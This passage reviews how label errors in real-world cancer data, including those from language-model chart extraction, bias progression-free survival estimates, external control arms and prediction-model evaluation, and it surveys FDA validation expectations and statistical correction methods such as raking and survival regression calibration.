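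GPT-5 assembled the final answers and then judged them using a different prompt, so the judge was not fully independent of the system it assessed. The systematic review *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* lists independence of the reference standard among ten criteria for appraising such studies, although it describes its scale as exploratory.

The Stanford team argues that in a cohort of 1,180 patients, chance agreement between mistakes by the extractor and the judge adds less than 0.1 percentage points of bias. A large sample reduces random variation, but not errors that both models make for the same reason. If both misread a certain phrase as evidence of metastasis in 2% of patients, the judge would wrongly approve those answers in 2% of patients whether the cohort had 300 or 30,000. The team also notes that the judge works from the raw record while the extractor uses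 a processed version. This should prevent errors caused by the processing, but not those caused by a shared misreading of the text.

The scoring rules also affect the result. The judge accepted "metastasis" as correct when a scan suggested it but no biopsy had confirmed it, because doctors at these meetings often have to act on scans alone. That suits a case summary but could be wrong for a study that requires confirmed metastases. Two of the 15 facts were date of birth and sex, which the team included to detect invented answers. Without them, accuracy was 95.9%. The date of the last CT scan scored lowest, at 92.1%, partly because scans from other hospitals caused confusion. None of the 15 facts was a date of progression.

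A language model could still reduce the work of validation if people checked its verdicts as they check the program's flags. Reviewers would check a random sample of the answers the model rejected and another of those it accepted, then weight the results to represent the whole cohort. The accepted answers need the larger sample because they include any errors that the extractor and the model share. Reviewers should also record their own answer before they see the model's verdict.

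### What regulators ask for

The FDA's nonbinding 2024 guidance describes what the agency expects from companies that use health records to support a drug application. The agency expects more validation when a decision requires more certainty. The most rigorous option is to verify the outcome for every patient. Companies can also verify only the flagged patients or only the unflagged ones, or measure accuracy in a sample.

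At 18 minutes per chart, verifying all 10,000 patients in the example would take 3,000 hours, verifying the 2,000 flagged patients would take 600, and reading the sample of 400 would take 120. Verifying every flagged patient would remove the false progressions but leave sensitivity at about 82%. For a rare outcome, the guidance suggests using a broad definition that catches nearly all the true cases, then verifying each patient it flags. This is less practical for progression, because a broad definition would flag a large share of the cohort.

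Before the study begins, the company should submit a protocol that describes its validation plan, including the reference standard, sampling method and accuracy measures. The FDA recommends standard forms and training for reviewers, and considers agreement statistics such as kappa useful. It also recommends calculating how label errors might change the study's result.

A company can rely on an earlier validation, ideally one from the same data source and a similar group of patients. An F1 score from a general test set of American lung cancer charts would therefore be weak support for a study of a new drug in British patients. For AI extraction, the protocol should state the algorithm's assumptions and parameters, the source of the data used to build it, whether experts supervised it, and the results of its validation.

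The guidance also notes that routine data do not typically capture progression dates or tumour response under trial criteria such as RECIST, so companies may have to explore substitute measures and justify them. It advises them to discuss those measures with the FDA. Even a company that extracted oncologists' judgements accurately would still have to explain why those judgements are a suitable endpoint.

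More recent changes have mostly concerned access to data. In December 2025, the FDA announced a policy that allows wider use of de-identified databases, including cancer registries and networks of health records. It published its final guidance on real-world evidence for medical devices on 18 December and has expected companies to follow it since 17 February 2026. *FDA loosens restrictions on using patient level*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, quotes the guidance as saying that a company's inability to obtain patient-level data does not rule out an evaluation. The company should explain how this lack affects its evidence. Without access to the charts, neither the company nor the FDA can repeat the chart review, so both depend on the database owner's validation.

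Castor (2026), a clinical research software company, reports that the FDA had also issued guidance on real-world data for drugs and biologics by March 2026. Castor describes the agency as relaxing privacy barriers while asking more about how data are structured and where they come from. *Key RWE and AI regulatory policy* (2026), an overview of the first half of the year by the data company IQVIA, includes ICH M14, an international guideline on using real-world data to study the safety of medicines. FDA officials said at a conference in June that submissions combining AI with real-world evidence are becoming more common (Eglovitch, 2026, *DIA: FDA officials discuss trends in AI, RWE in submissions*).

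## Estimating and correcting the bias in survival results

Chart review shows how often labels are wrong, but not how far the errors move a median or a hazard ratio. A program that misses a fifth of progressions could lengthen median progression-free survival (PFS) by a few weeks or by many months, depending on how late the missed events eventually appear and how many false events offset them. Researchers can estimate this bias by simulating the errors, and can sometimes remove part of it with a validation sample of patients who have both the routine label and a reference standard.

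### Wrong events and late events

Ackerman, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement error and bias in real-world oncology endpoints*, distinguish two sources of bias. Misclassification bias comes from how researchers establish progression, for instance when a simplified rule misses a real event or flags a false one. Surveillance bias comes from the timing of patients' examinations. Many of the team work for the drug company Johnson & Johnson, and one works for Flatiron.

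Suppose a patient's myeloma progresses on day 53 of treatment. In a trial with visits every 28 days, doctors find the progression at the second visit, on day 56, three days late. In routine care, the gaps between visits vary. One invented patient in the paper attends on days 27, 145, 171, 184 and 217. On that schedule, doctors would not find the progression until day 145, about three months late. If the myeloma progressed on day 140 instead, they would find it five days late.

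In a randomized trial, both arms follow the same scan schedule, so similar delays affect both and largely cancel in the comparison. *The frequency of assessment of progression in randomized oncology clinical trials* found that, in papers from three cancer journals, trials with less frequent scans had longer median PFS in both arms, but their hazard ratios did not differ. Late detection may not fully explain the longer medians, since investigators may plan fewer scans when they expect a cancer to grow slowly.

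*Differential frequency in imaging-based outcome measurement* (Adamson et al., 2022) examined how often patients on different treatments had scans in routine care, then used simulations to estimate how differences in scan frequency would affect comparisons between the treatments. According to Flatiron Health, the study found that scan frequency can differ by type of treatment and that researchers should allow for the resulting bias.

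Suppose two drugs are equally good, with a constant risk of progression and a true median PFS of 26 weeks. Patients on the first drug have scans every 8 weeks, and patients on the second every 12 weeks. Both groups have a scan at week 24, when 47% of patients have progressed. The share passes 50% by the next scan, so the measured median PFS is 32 weeks for the first drug and 36 weeks for the second. The second drug appears to add four weeks to median PFS only because its patients were scanned less often.

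### The myeloma simulation

Ackerman and colleagues simulated an external control arm of 365 people with newly diagnosed myeloma. They based the simulation on the control arm of an earlier trial, which had a median PFS of 34.2 months and a median overall survival of 66.4 months. They drew each patient's times at random, assuming constant risk. Visits were 28 days apart, so they moved each progression to the next visit and treated the resulting times as correct. They then added errors, recalculated the median and repeated the process 1,000 times.

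Their definitions of sensitivity and specificity differ from the usual ones because they concern the PFS time rather than a yes-or-no label. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a correct recorded PFS among those whose PFS truly ended in progression. Specificity is the same share among those whose PFS truly ended in death or censoring.

The size of each error matters as much as its frequency. For a missed progression, the team added a random delay with a median of 34.2 months, so many of these patients died or left follow-up before anyone recorded the progression. For a false progression, they picked a random date between the start of treatment and the true end of PFS, which halves the patient's PFS on average. For irregular visits, they drew gaps between visits that were most often about 28 days but varied widely.

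| Errors added | Average bias in median PFS | Range of 95% of runs | Runs with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular visits | +0.67 months | −7.4 to +8.7 | 5.3% |
| Half of progressions missed | +13 months | +3.7 to +22 | 88.2% |
| False events in 20% of the other patients | −6.4 months | −14 to +0.93 | 56.8% |
| Missed and false events | +4.8 months | −3.7 to +13 | 15.9% |
| Missed events, false events and irregular visits | +5.9 months | −2.3 to +15 | 27.6% |

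Irregular visits alone had little effect. A significant difference appeared in 5.3% of runs, about the share expected by chance at the 5% level. But the 0.67-month delay is small partly because the median is nearly three years. The same delay would be 12% of the 5.5-month median that Flatiron found in its lung cancer sample, and scans for solid tumours are often further apart than myeloma blood tests.

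Missed events also cause less bias in cancers that kill quickly. If a patient dies three weeks after an unrecorded progression, the recorded PFS is only three weeks too long.

### Do the errors add up to more than their sum?

Ackerman and colleagues conclude that misclassification and irregular visits together can produce a bias greater than the sum of their separate biases, but their figures give this little support. Misclassification alone produced a bias of +4.8 months and irregular visits alone +0.67, for a sum of about 5.5. The combined bias was 5.9 months, or 0.4 more. If missed and false events are counted separately, the sum is 13 − 6.4 + 0.67, or about 7.3 months, which is larger than the combined bias.

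The ranges in the table are about 15 to 18 months wide, so no single study of this size could detect an excess of 0.4 months. The averages are more precise because each comes from 1,000 runs. Even so, a rough calculation from the published ranges puts the 95% confidence interval for the excess at about zero to 0.9 months.

The share of runs with a significant difference rose from 15.9% to 27.6% when the team added irregular visits to misclassification. A one-month shift is almost undetectable alone, but it can push a difference that is already near the significance threshold over it, so the rise does not require any interaction between the errors.

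### Errors that cancel in the curve

When half of progressions were missed and a fifth of the other patients had false events, the true and recorded curves looked similar, and in most runs they did not differ significantly. The errors offset each other because late events raised the curve and early ones lowered it. Many individual patients still had the wrong progression-free survival, some by years.

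This balance depends on how many patients progress, so it may not hold in another group. If PFS ends in progression for 80 of 100 patients, the same error rates give 40 patients a late event and four a false early one. If it ends in progression for only 30, they give 15 patients a late event and 14 a false early one. The labelling rule is equally accurate in both groups, but it lengthens PFS far more in the first. A rule that reproduces a trial's median PFS in one cancer could therefore fail to do so in another, or in the same cancer after a better drug arrives.

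### What this does to an external control arm

If errors make PFS too long in the control arm, a new drug looks worse than it is. With a bias of 5.9 months, controls whose true median PFS is 34.2 months would appear to have a median of 40.1. A drug that extended median PFS to 40 months would then seem to have no effect. If false events instead made PFS in the control arm too short, a useless drug could appear effective.

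Response rates can differ too, although surveillance affects them less because they measure whether the tumour shrank, not when. *Outcome-specific differences between randomized trials and real-world studies of CDK4/6 inhibitors* compared studies of this class of breast cancer drugs and found a response rate of 51.8% in routine care and 36.6% in trials, after adjusting for differences between the studies.

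The gap may not be due to healthier patients in routine care, because the share whose cancer grew was also higher there (12.3% against 8.9%), although that difference could be due to chance. The rates of shrinkage and growth could both be higher because changes were judged without size thresholds, or because studies left patients without a scan out of the denominator. Each explanation requires a different correction, so researchers need to know how the labels went wrong before adjusting the results.

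### Shifting the whole survival curve

An older method, regression calibration, estimates the average error in a validation sample and subtracts it from every patient's recorded time. This works poorly for survival times. *Regression calibration for time-to-event outcomes* (Ackerman, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with ten patients in which the average error is 3.5, so a patient with a recorded time of 2 gets a corrected time of −1.5. The method also leaves each patient's event status unchanged, so it doesn't correct progressions that were recorded in error.

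Their alternative, survival regression calibration, corrects the curve instead of the patients. It uses the Weibull model, in which the share of patients still free of the event at time t is exp(−(t/scale)^shape). The scale stretches or compresses the curve along the time axis. The shape determines whether the risk rises over time (above 1), stays constant (1) or falls (below 1). The median is scale × (ln 2)^(1/shape). The correction has four steps:

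1. Fit a Weibull curve to the routine PFS of the whole cohort.
2. In the validation sample, fit one curve to the routine PFS and another to the reference PFS of the same patients.
3. Subtract the routine curve's shape and the logarithm of its scale from those of the reference curve.
4. Add these two differences to the values for the whole cohort and calculate the new median.

The team tested this on the control arm of MAIA, a myeloma trial. They treated the trial's own PFS as the truth and created a version resembling routine-care PFS by applying simplified progression criteria to the same patients. The simplified criteria lowered the shape from 0.97 to 0.92 and the logarithm of the scale from 3.92 to 3.86. By the formula above, these changes reduce the median from 34.5 to 31.9 months, close to the 34.8 and 32.2 months the team reports. With a random 40% of patients as the validation sample,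 the correction raised the median from 32.2 to 34.5 months.

This result is accurate, but the conditions were favourable. The validation sample came from the same trial, both labels were based on the same visits, and two in five patients had a reference label. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected median, 28.5 to 41.6 months, also includes the uncorrected median.

In simulations of 365 patients where an error in the scale lengthened median PFS by 11.9 months, ordinary regression calibration left a bias of 7.0 months and the new method left almost none. But the team generated the survival times from Weibull curves, so the simulated data matched the method's assumptions by design. In a Weibull curve, the risk can only rise, fall or stay constant over time. Many patients with an aggressive cancer progress at the first scan and fewer at later ones, and a single Weibull curve would fit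 that pattern badly.

### Correcting the share who have progressed

Cumulative incidence curve correction adjusts the share of patients recorded as having had the event by each time point. It requires no assumption about the shape of the survival curve. Edwards, Cole and colleagues (2026), in *Risk functions with outcome measurement error*, give the formula:

corrected share = (recorded share − b) / (a − b)

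Here a is the chance that a patient who has had the event by that time is recorded as having had it, and b is the chance that a patient who has not had it is recorded as having had it. Suppose 40% of patients have progressed by 12 months, a is 80% and b is 5%. The records will show progression in 0.8 × 40% + 0.05 × 60%, or 35%, of patients. The formula recovers the true share: (0.35 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 0.40. Researchers repeat the calculation at each time point and do not let the corrected share fall over time, since patients can't return to being event-free.

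Researchers can estimate a and b separately at each time if the validation sample is large. With a smaller sample, they can assume constant error rates and estimate only three numbers: the probability of detecting an event on time, the rate of false events, and the rate at which doctors later find missed events.

Edwards and colleagues tested the method on deaths among 3,764 people with HIV. A simple match of names and birth dates to a state's death records found 214 deaths, while a careful review had found 432. The simple match gave a 10-year risk of death of 6.9%, when the true risk was 13.7%. Using reviewed deaths from a random sample of 376 patients, the three-number version corrected the risk to 13.2%. The confidence interval was wide (7.6% to 18.8%) because the sample contained only 33 deaths.

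Correcting the estimate can also make it less accurate. In one simulation of 5,000 patients, the true two-year risk was 20% and the data contained both missed and false events. These errors partly cancelled, so the uncorrected estimate was only 2.4 percentage points too high. With 200 validated patients, the time-by-time correction had a larger average bias of 3.3 points, and its typical error, combining bias and chance, was about 10 points. The three-number correction had almost no average bias, but its typical error was 4.4 points, compared with 2.5 for the uncorrected estimate. It needed roughly 500 validated patients to be more accurate than the uncorrected estimate.

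### Raking

A study that compares treatments usually needs a corrected hazard ratio. Raking provides one by analysing only the validated patients, after adjusting their weights so that they better represent the whole cohort.

Suppose a program has flagged progression in 300 of 1,000 patients and reviewers read a random 100 charts, so each chart represents ten patients. By chance, 36 of the 100 are flagged, and they represent 360 patients when only 300 were flagged. Raking corrects this by lowering the weight of each flagged chart to 8.3 and raising the weight of each unflagged chart to 10.9. If reviewers confirm progression in 30 of the flagged charts and find it in four of the unflagged charts, the estimated share of patients who progressed falls from 34% to 29%.

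For a hazard ratio, matching the number of flagged patients is not enough. In *Raking and Regression Calibration*, Oh, Shepherd and colleagues (2019) first fit the survival model to the error-prone data for the whole cohort. They then calculate each patient's influence, which is roughly how much the result would change without that patient. They change the validated patients' weights as little as needed for the weighted total of these patients' influences to match the total for the whole cohort. Finally, they refit the model on only the validated patients, using their correct labels and the new weights.

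Raking does not require a model of how the errors arose, but it does require correct reference labels and a known, nonzero chance of selection for each patient. If the error-prone labels are poor, the weights add little information. *Addressing errors in multiple variables using generalized raking and cumulative probability models* (Kawaguchi and Li, 2026) extends the approach to cumulative probability models in a study of weight gain in pregnancy.

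The precision gained from raking varies. Oh and colleagues simulated 2,000 patients and validated 200 of them. When events were common and only their timing was wrong, raking reduced the standard error of the log hazard ratio from 0.098 to about 0.059. Without raking, reviewers would have had to read about 550 charts to achieve the same precision. When events were rarer and another variable also contained errors, the gain was equivalent to reading only about 80 extra charts.

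The team also used records from an HIV clinic that had checked every patient's data. Only 35% of the recorded AIDS-related illnesses were real. The uncorrected hazard ratios were about 31% off, and the one for age was in the wrong direction. Regression calibration barely helped because it was not designed for false events. Raking gave estimates close to the true hazard ratios, with narrower confidence intervals than an analysis of the validated patients alone.

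### Estimating the bias without a validation sample

Researchers can't always create a validation sample. The full trial criteria for myeloma require urine tests that many clinics never order, so a chart review can't establish what a trial would have recorded. For solid tumours, however, radiologists may be able to reread archived scans.

Quantitative bias analysis uses plausible ranges for error rates that have not been measured. Researchers base the ranges on published studies or expert opinion, draw values from them, correct the result, and repeat this many times. The spread of the corrected results reflects uncertainty about the error rates as well as chance. Edwards and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a study. If an expert thinks that doctors find 20% of missed events within ten days, and has seen about 100 such cases, researchers draw values for that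 percentage with the same uncertainty as if a study had found 20 out of 100.

*Quantitative bias analyses to address measurement error in time-to-event endpoints* (Ackerman, Gan and colleagues, 2026) applied this to people in Flatiron's data with newly diagnosed myeloma who had all received lenalidomide and dexamethasone. Their median PFS was 35.5 months. With advice from clinicians, the team assumed that routine care detects half of progressions one to two months late and that 20% of patients who do not progress have a false event one to two months early. They simulated 1,000 groups with these errors and irregular visits, and calculated the inputs for both curve corrections from each group.

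The average inputs to cumulative incidence curve correction were a 0.83 probability of detecting a progression on time, 0.0027 false events per month and a late-detection rate of 0.07 per month. The average inputs to survival regression calibration were changes of −0.11 in the logarithm of the scale parameter and −0.014 in the shape parameter.

| Estimate | Median PFS | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
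| Uncorrected | 35.5 months | 30.4 to 46.4 |
| Cumulative incidence curve correction | 30.9 months | 4.0 to 49.2 |
| Survival regression calibration | 32.8 months | 27.3 to 40.3 |

The team concludes that plausible errors have little effect on the median, but this depends heavily on the assumption that errors move events by only a month or two. The 2024 simulation used the same error rates, 50% and 20%, but allowed much larger errors in the dates, and missed events alone added 13 months. The analysis therefore needs evidence on how long missed progressions stay hidden, as well as expert opinion on how often routine care misses them.

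The inputs for the curve correction are also hard to reconcile with the assumptions behind them. A late-detection rate of 0.07 per month implies an average delay of about 14 months, but the simulated delays were one or two months. With the three average inputs, the formula of Edwards and colleagues gives about 47% of patients with an event by 35.5 months, compared with 50% on the uncorrected curve. That would lengthen the median slightly, whereas the published correction shortens it to 30.9 months. The published median must therefore depend on the spread of inputs across the simulations or on another step in the calculation. Its interval starts at four months, which suggests that some inputs produced implausible curves.

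The method is more transparent when used to calculate how large the errors would have to be to change a study's conclusion. Suppose 32% of patients in a single-arm trial have progressed by 12 months, compared with a recorded 40% in the external control arm. If the control records miss no real progressions, false events in about 12% of the progression-free controls would explain the whole difference. If the records also miss 10% of real progressions, the figure would be about 16%. Readers can then judge whether such error rates are plausible.

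### When correction fails

Correcting a result with error rates from another population can move it further from the truth. In the earlier example, 40% of patients had progressed by 12 months, but the records, which captured 80% of progressions, showed 35%. If a researcher instead used a sensitivity of 95% from a hospital with better notes, the corrected figure would be 33%, which is further from 40% than the uncorrected figure.

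The validation sample does not need the same risk of progression as the cohort. In simulations by Edwards and colleagues, the two-year risk was 35% in the validation sample and 20% in the main group, but the correction still worked because the error rates were the same. Researchers therefore need to compare the two groups on features that affect errors, such as how often patients have scans and how oncologists write their notes.

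Differential error, where error rates differ between the groups being compared, is a particular problem for a correction that uses the same rates for everyone. Suppose 40% of patients on each of two drugs progress within a year, and the records wrongly show progression in 5% of the rest. The records capture 90% of progressions on the first drug, whose patients have frequent scans, and 70% on the second. They therefore show progression in 39% of patients on the first drug and 31% on the second. Correcting both figures with the average sensitivity of 80% and the 5% false-positive rate gives 45.3% and 34.7%, which widens the false difference from 8 to nearly 11 percentage points.

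*Mitigation of biases in estimating hazard ratios*, a study of influenza vaccines, found that its correction worked even with the wrong sensitivities, as long as the ratio of the two groups' sensitivities was right. This held only when few people had the event. Progression is common in advanced cancer, so researchers would need accurate rates for each group and validated patients from each group.

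A correction also fails when its assumptions about the errors are wrong. The three-number version of the curve correction assumes constant error rates, but these can change if a clinic documents progression more carefully after joining a trial network, or if a data company changes its extraction model. Corrections also performed poorly when Edwards and colleagues added errors to the reference dates of death. Reference dates for progression are likely to be less accurate than dates of death, since even experienced radiologists often disagree about when progression occurred.

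Neither curve correction removes the bias that arises when the control arm has sicker patients, or when patients enter a database only because they lived long enough to have a genetic test.

### Choosing which charts to validate

Small validation samples give imprecise corrections, so researchers may want to choose the most informative charts to review. One method is Neyman allocation, in which the number of charts chosen from each group of patients is proportional to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of the label within that group.

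In the earlier example, a program flagged 2,000 of 10,000 patients, and 90% of the flagged charts and 5% of the others showed real progression. The standard deviation of progression is 0.30 in the flagged group and 0.22 in the unflagged group, so Neyman allocation would assign about 100 of 400 charts to the flagged group and 300 to the unflagged one. The margin of error for the total number of progressions would be about 230 patients, compared with 255 if reviewers read 200 charts from each group. But a simple random sample of 400 charts, weighted afterwards to match the number of flagged patients, would have about the same margin as Neyman allocation.

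Hahn, Schneeweiss and Wang (2025), in *Adaptive multi-wave sampling for efficient chart validation*, reached a similar conclusion in simulations of positive predictive value, where random sampling often did about as well as Neyman allocation. They also warn that Neyman allocation can stop sampling a group if its first few charts happen to agree. Setting a minimum number of charts per group prevents this.

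Targeting may help more when the aim is to estimate the relationship between two variables. In *Overcoming data challenges to measure whole-person health in electronic health records*, Lotspeich, Tahir and colleagues (2025) studied whether people in poorer general health were more likely to go to hospital. The study was not about cancer, and its errors were in the measure of health, not the outcome. They had records for 1,000 patients but money to check only 100, so they checked them in waves.

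They first checked four patients' charts to test the instructions, then 48 more, selected evenly from four groups defined by recorded health and hospital use. They used preliminary error rates from these charts to simulate five ways of choosing the last 48. Residual sampling, which selects the patients whose outcomes the uncorrected model predicts worst, was the most precise. The team used it to choose the 24 patients whose hospital visits were most unexpected and the 24 whose lack of visits was most unexpected. For a study of PFS, the equivalent might be patients whose records show early progression despite a good prognosis, or no progression despite a poor one.

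In the uncorrected data, each additional health problem was associated with 10% higher odds of a hospital visit. The corrected estimate was 21% after the first 52 charts were validated (95% confidence interval 17% to 25%) and 12% after all 100 (9% to 15%). These intervals do not overlap, even though both estimates describe the same 1,000 patients and the second also uses the first 52 charts. The method therefore probably understated the uncertainty, at least in the first estimate. The recorded values were mostly correct, so the study was an easy test of the correction.

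The way researchers select charts for review also limits which corrections they can use. Residual sampling gives most patients no chance of selection, which suits the statistical model that Lotspeich and colleagues used but rules out raking. *Improved Generalized Raking Estimators to Address Dependent Covariate and Failure-Time Outcome Error* (2020) tests raking with designs that oversample patients with recorded events but still sample the rest, and notes that statisticians have not studied such combinations well. Researchers who plan to use raking can still oversample patients with large residuals, provided that every other patient has some known chance of selection.

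## Training and testing models on imperfect labels

The corrections for survival curves adjust a group average, whereas a prediction model estimates the risk for each patient. Researchers use labels both to train the model and to measure how well it works, so label errors affect both steps.

### What a model learns from wrong labels

Suppose researchers train a model to predict whether a patient's cancer will progress within a year. Their labels have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and these rates are the same for every kind of patient. Among 100 patients with a true risk of 60%, the labels record 48 of the 60 progressions and add two false ones, so a model that fits the labels well will predict a risk of 50% for these patients.

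In general, real events contribute sensitivity × true risk to the observed risk, and false events contribute (1 − specificity) × (1 − true risk). Adding the two and collecting terms gives a formula that Zawistowski, Sussman and colleagues (2017), in *Corrected ROC analysis for misclassified binary outcomes*, apply to health records:

observed risk = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true risk

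With the labels in the example, the observed risk is 5% plus three-quarters of the true risk:

| True risk | 10% | 20% | 30% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk the model learns | 12.5% | 20% | 27.5% | 50% | 72.5% |

The model still ranks patients in the same order by their risk of progression, because the observed risk rises with the true risk whenever sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 100%. But its calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and the number of events that occur, is poor. If doctors order an extra scan for every patient with a predicted risk of at least 55%, they will miss patients whose true risk is between 55% and 67%.

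The methods paper *Calibration* warns that researchers assess calibration far less often than ranking, although a model that ranks patients well can still give unreliable risk estimates. *Developing Clinical Prediction Models Using Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data* examined Dutch records and found that changing the definition of a first cardiovascular event, for instance by counting only diagnosis codes, changed the share of patients counted as having one. The models' calibration shifted substantially, but they ranked patients about as well as before.

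Even purely random label errors make it harder for a model to learn to rank patients from a limited number of cases. With the labels above, a true difference of 10 percentage points between two groups would appear as 7.5. For risks near 30%, researchers would need about 1.7 times as many patients to measure the difference equally precisely.

### What wrong labels do to a test

Researchers usually measure ranking by the AUROC, or AUC for short, which compares random pairs of patients, one with the event and one without. When the test labels contain errors, some of these comparisons involve the wrong patients. Suppose the errors are unrelated to the model's score, both among patients who truly had the event and among those who truly did not. There are then three kinds of pair:

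- If both labels are right, the model ranks the pair correctly with a probability equal to the true AUC.
- If both are wrong, the patients have swapped places, and the probability is 1 minus the true AUC.
- If only one is wrong, both patients belong to the same true class, and the probability is one half.

Weighting these by how often each kind of pair occurs gives

observed AUC − 0.5 = (positive predictive value + negative predictive value − 1) × (true AUC − 0.5)

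Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, derive the same shrinkage factor in a more general form.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients progress. The labels correctly record progression in 240 of them and wrongly record it in 35 others, so the positive predictive value is 240/275, or 87%. Of the 725 patients with no recorded progression, 665 are truly progression-free, so the negative predictive value is 92%. The factor is the sum of these two values minus 1, or 0.79. Measured against these labels, a model with a true AUC of 0.80 would score 0.5 + 0.79 × 0.30, or about 0.74, and a perfect model would score about 0.90.

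The loss is larger for rare events, because false events then make up a larger share of recorded events. If 5% of patients progressed, the same sensitivity and specificity would reduce an AUC of 0.80 to 0.63. In simulations by Zawistowski and colleagues with a baseline risk of 1%, mislabeling 5% of events and 5% of non-events cut the AUC from 0.758 to 0.560. At a baseline risk of 20%, the same error rates cut it from 0.743 to 0.704. Correcting the model for the errors barely changed the measured AUC if the test labels were left uncorrected.

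Other measures suffer too. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated tests of diagnostic models against labels that a language model had extracted from radiology reports. If 1,000 of 10,000 patients have a disease, and the labels catch all of them but have a specificity of 90%, the labels also mark 900 healthy patients as diseased. A perfect diagnostic model flags only the real 1,000 of these 1,900, so its sensitivity appears to be 53%. (The paper's abstract gives this figure for a specificity of 95%, which would actually produce 69%.)

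Zawistowski and colleagues also measured the effect in real records, using about a million US veterans aged 65 to 80. Their model predicted hospital admission within three years from age, sex, smoking, prescriptions and existing illnesses. The veterans' health system had recorded an admission for 12.6% of patients, but adding Medicare insurance records raised this to 30.9%. The model's AUC was 0.669 with the complete outcomes and 0.592 when the team trained and tested it on the incomplete ones.

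If the missing admissions had been random, the formula would have predicted about 0.634. The actual drop was larger, which suggests that admissions were missing from the veterans' records more often for some kinds of patient than for others. The team also observed this directly. Retraining the model on incomplete outcomes may also have contributed to the drop.

### When errors depend on the patient

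*Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification* (2023) calls errors covariate-related when their probability depends on a patient's characteristics. Such errors can rank patients by risk in the wrong order. If labels catch 90% of events in patients with a true risk of 50%, but only 70% in patients with a true risk of 60%, the observed risks are 45% and 42%. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) gives conditions under which the ranking stays correct despite such errors. Roughly, the observed risk must still rise with the true risk.

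Missing deaths provide a realistic example. The counts in Carrigan and colleagues' lung cancer study imply that Flatiron's data contained 92% of deaths in White patients and 85% in Black patients. Suppose both groups have a true risk of death of 60% over some period. What a model learns depends on how researchers treat the patients whose deaths they missed:

| Treatment of patients with a missed death | Risk learned at 92% capture | Risk learned at 85% capture |
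|---|---|---|
| Counted as survivors | 55% | 51% |
| Censored just before death | 57% | 54% |
| Left out of the training data | 58% | 56% |

The first row is the true risk multiplied by the capture rate. In the second row, patients whose deaths were missed count as alive and under observation until they leave the data, so the recorded death rate at any moment is 92% or 85% of the true rate. The true survival rate is 40%, so the learned risks are 1 − 0.4^0.92 and 1 − 0.4^0.85. The third row assumes that researchers followed every survivor to the end of the period.

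Censoring would recover the true 60% risk if patients left for reasons unrelated to their health and the clinic lost track of patients who would survive as often as those who would die. But many of the patients whose deaths Flatiron missed had presumably stopped coming because they were dying, so a survival model would probably estimate risks closer to 57% and 54%.

The model would thus predict a lower risk of death for Black patients than for equally ill White patients. Removing race from the predictors might not help, because a model can learn the same difference from a patient's region or clinic. Testing on more data from the same source would not reveal the problem. A model trained with missed deaths counted as survival would predict a 51% risk for Black patients, 51% would be recorded as having died, and its calibration would look perfect in both groups.

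A similar problem arises when a label requires a test that only some patients receive. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) gives the example of sepsis definitions that require a blood culture and so count patients without one as negative. Likewise, a cancer patient who isn't scanned may have no recorded progression. If doctors scan older patients less often, a model could learn to underestimate their risk of progression.

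Errors that depend on the patient can also make a model look better than it is. In one of Zawistowski and colleagues' simulations, false events were most common in high-risk patients and missed events were most common in low-risk ones, and the measured AUC was about 0.05 too high. This could happen in oncology if abstractors were more likely to read an ambiguous note as progression when they knew the patient had stage IV disease. A model that used stage as a predictor would then appear too accurate because some of its predictions would match the abstractors' errors.

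### When the answer is already in the data

Suppose a program takes both the label and the predictors from the note that Ruth's oncologist wrote on 27 September. The note reports progression, a new spot in her liver and a plan to change treatment. A model that predicted progression from the spot and the plan would score well. But the oncologist recorded both after learning that the cancer had progressed, so nobody could have used them to predict it.

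Researchers can reduce this circularity by taking predictors from earlier notes and outcomes from later ones. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) does this without manually labelling outcomes, and its trained model slightly outperformed the general-purpose GPT-5. Separating notes by date is not enough, because clinical notes contain repeated and templated text, as the paper acknowledges. If a later note repeats an earlier statement and a program treats it as a new outcome, the predictors already contain the answer.

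Using treatment changes to define both a predictor and the outcome can cause circularity. If researchers define progression as the start of a new drug and use the length of the current treatment as a predictor, a short treatment almost guarantees an early "progression". The model would then predict well even if all those patients had changed drugs because of side effects.

Errors shared by the model and the labels have the same effect. In one scenario that Chavoshi and colleagues describe, 30% of patients have a disease, the labels have a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and the model being tested has a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. If the model's errors are independent of the label errors, the model appears to have a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 77%. If the errors overlap as much as possible, it appears to have a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 89%. (These figures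 follow from the paper's definitions. The paper prints 81.6% and 95.2% for the second case, which are the shares of the model's positive and negative results that agree with the labels.) A language model tested on labels from a closely related language model could also appear more accurate than it is.

A model trained on machine-made labels can learn to reproduce their errors. *Multi-Task LLM with LoRA Fine-Tuning for Automated Cancer Staging and Biomarker Extraction* (2026) used text-matching rules to label pathology reports, then trained a language model to approximate the rules' decisions. A high score against those labels would mostly show that the model had learned to imitate the rules. However, experts had checked 7,481 of the reports (about 70%), which makes the labels much more credible than unchecked ones.

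### Two prediction studies from 2026

CureMD, a US company that sells health record software, trained models to predict whether chemotherapy would fail. *Leveraging Large Language Models and Survival Analysis for Early Prediction* (Shahid, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model extracted three kinds of failure from oncologists' notes: cancer progression that ended the treatment, side effects that ended it, and death or entry to a hospice. The team then trained a random survival forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees that group patients by how long they go without treatment failure.

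The model achieved a C-index of 0.73 for 3,409 people with breast cancer. The C-index, the survival-analysis version of the AUC, measures how often a model gives the higher risk to whichever of two patients has the event first. The model also predicted failure by day 431 with 72% accuracy, but the team chose that day because it gave the best results, which tends to overstate a model's accuracy.

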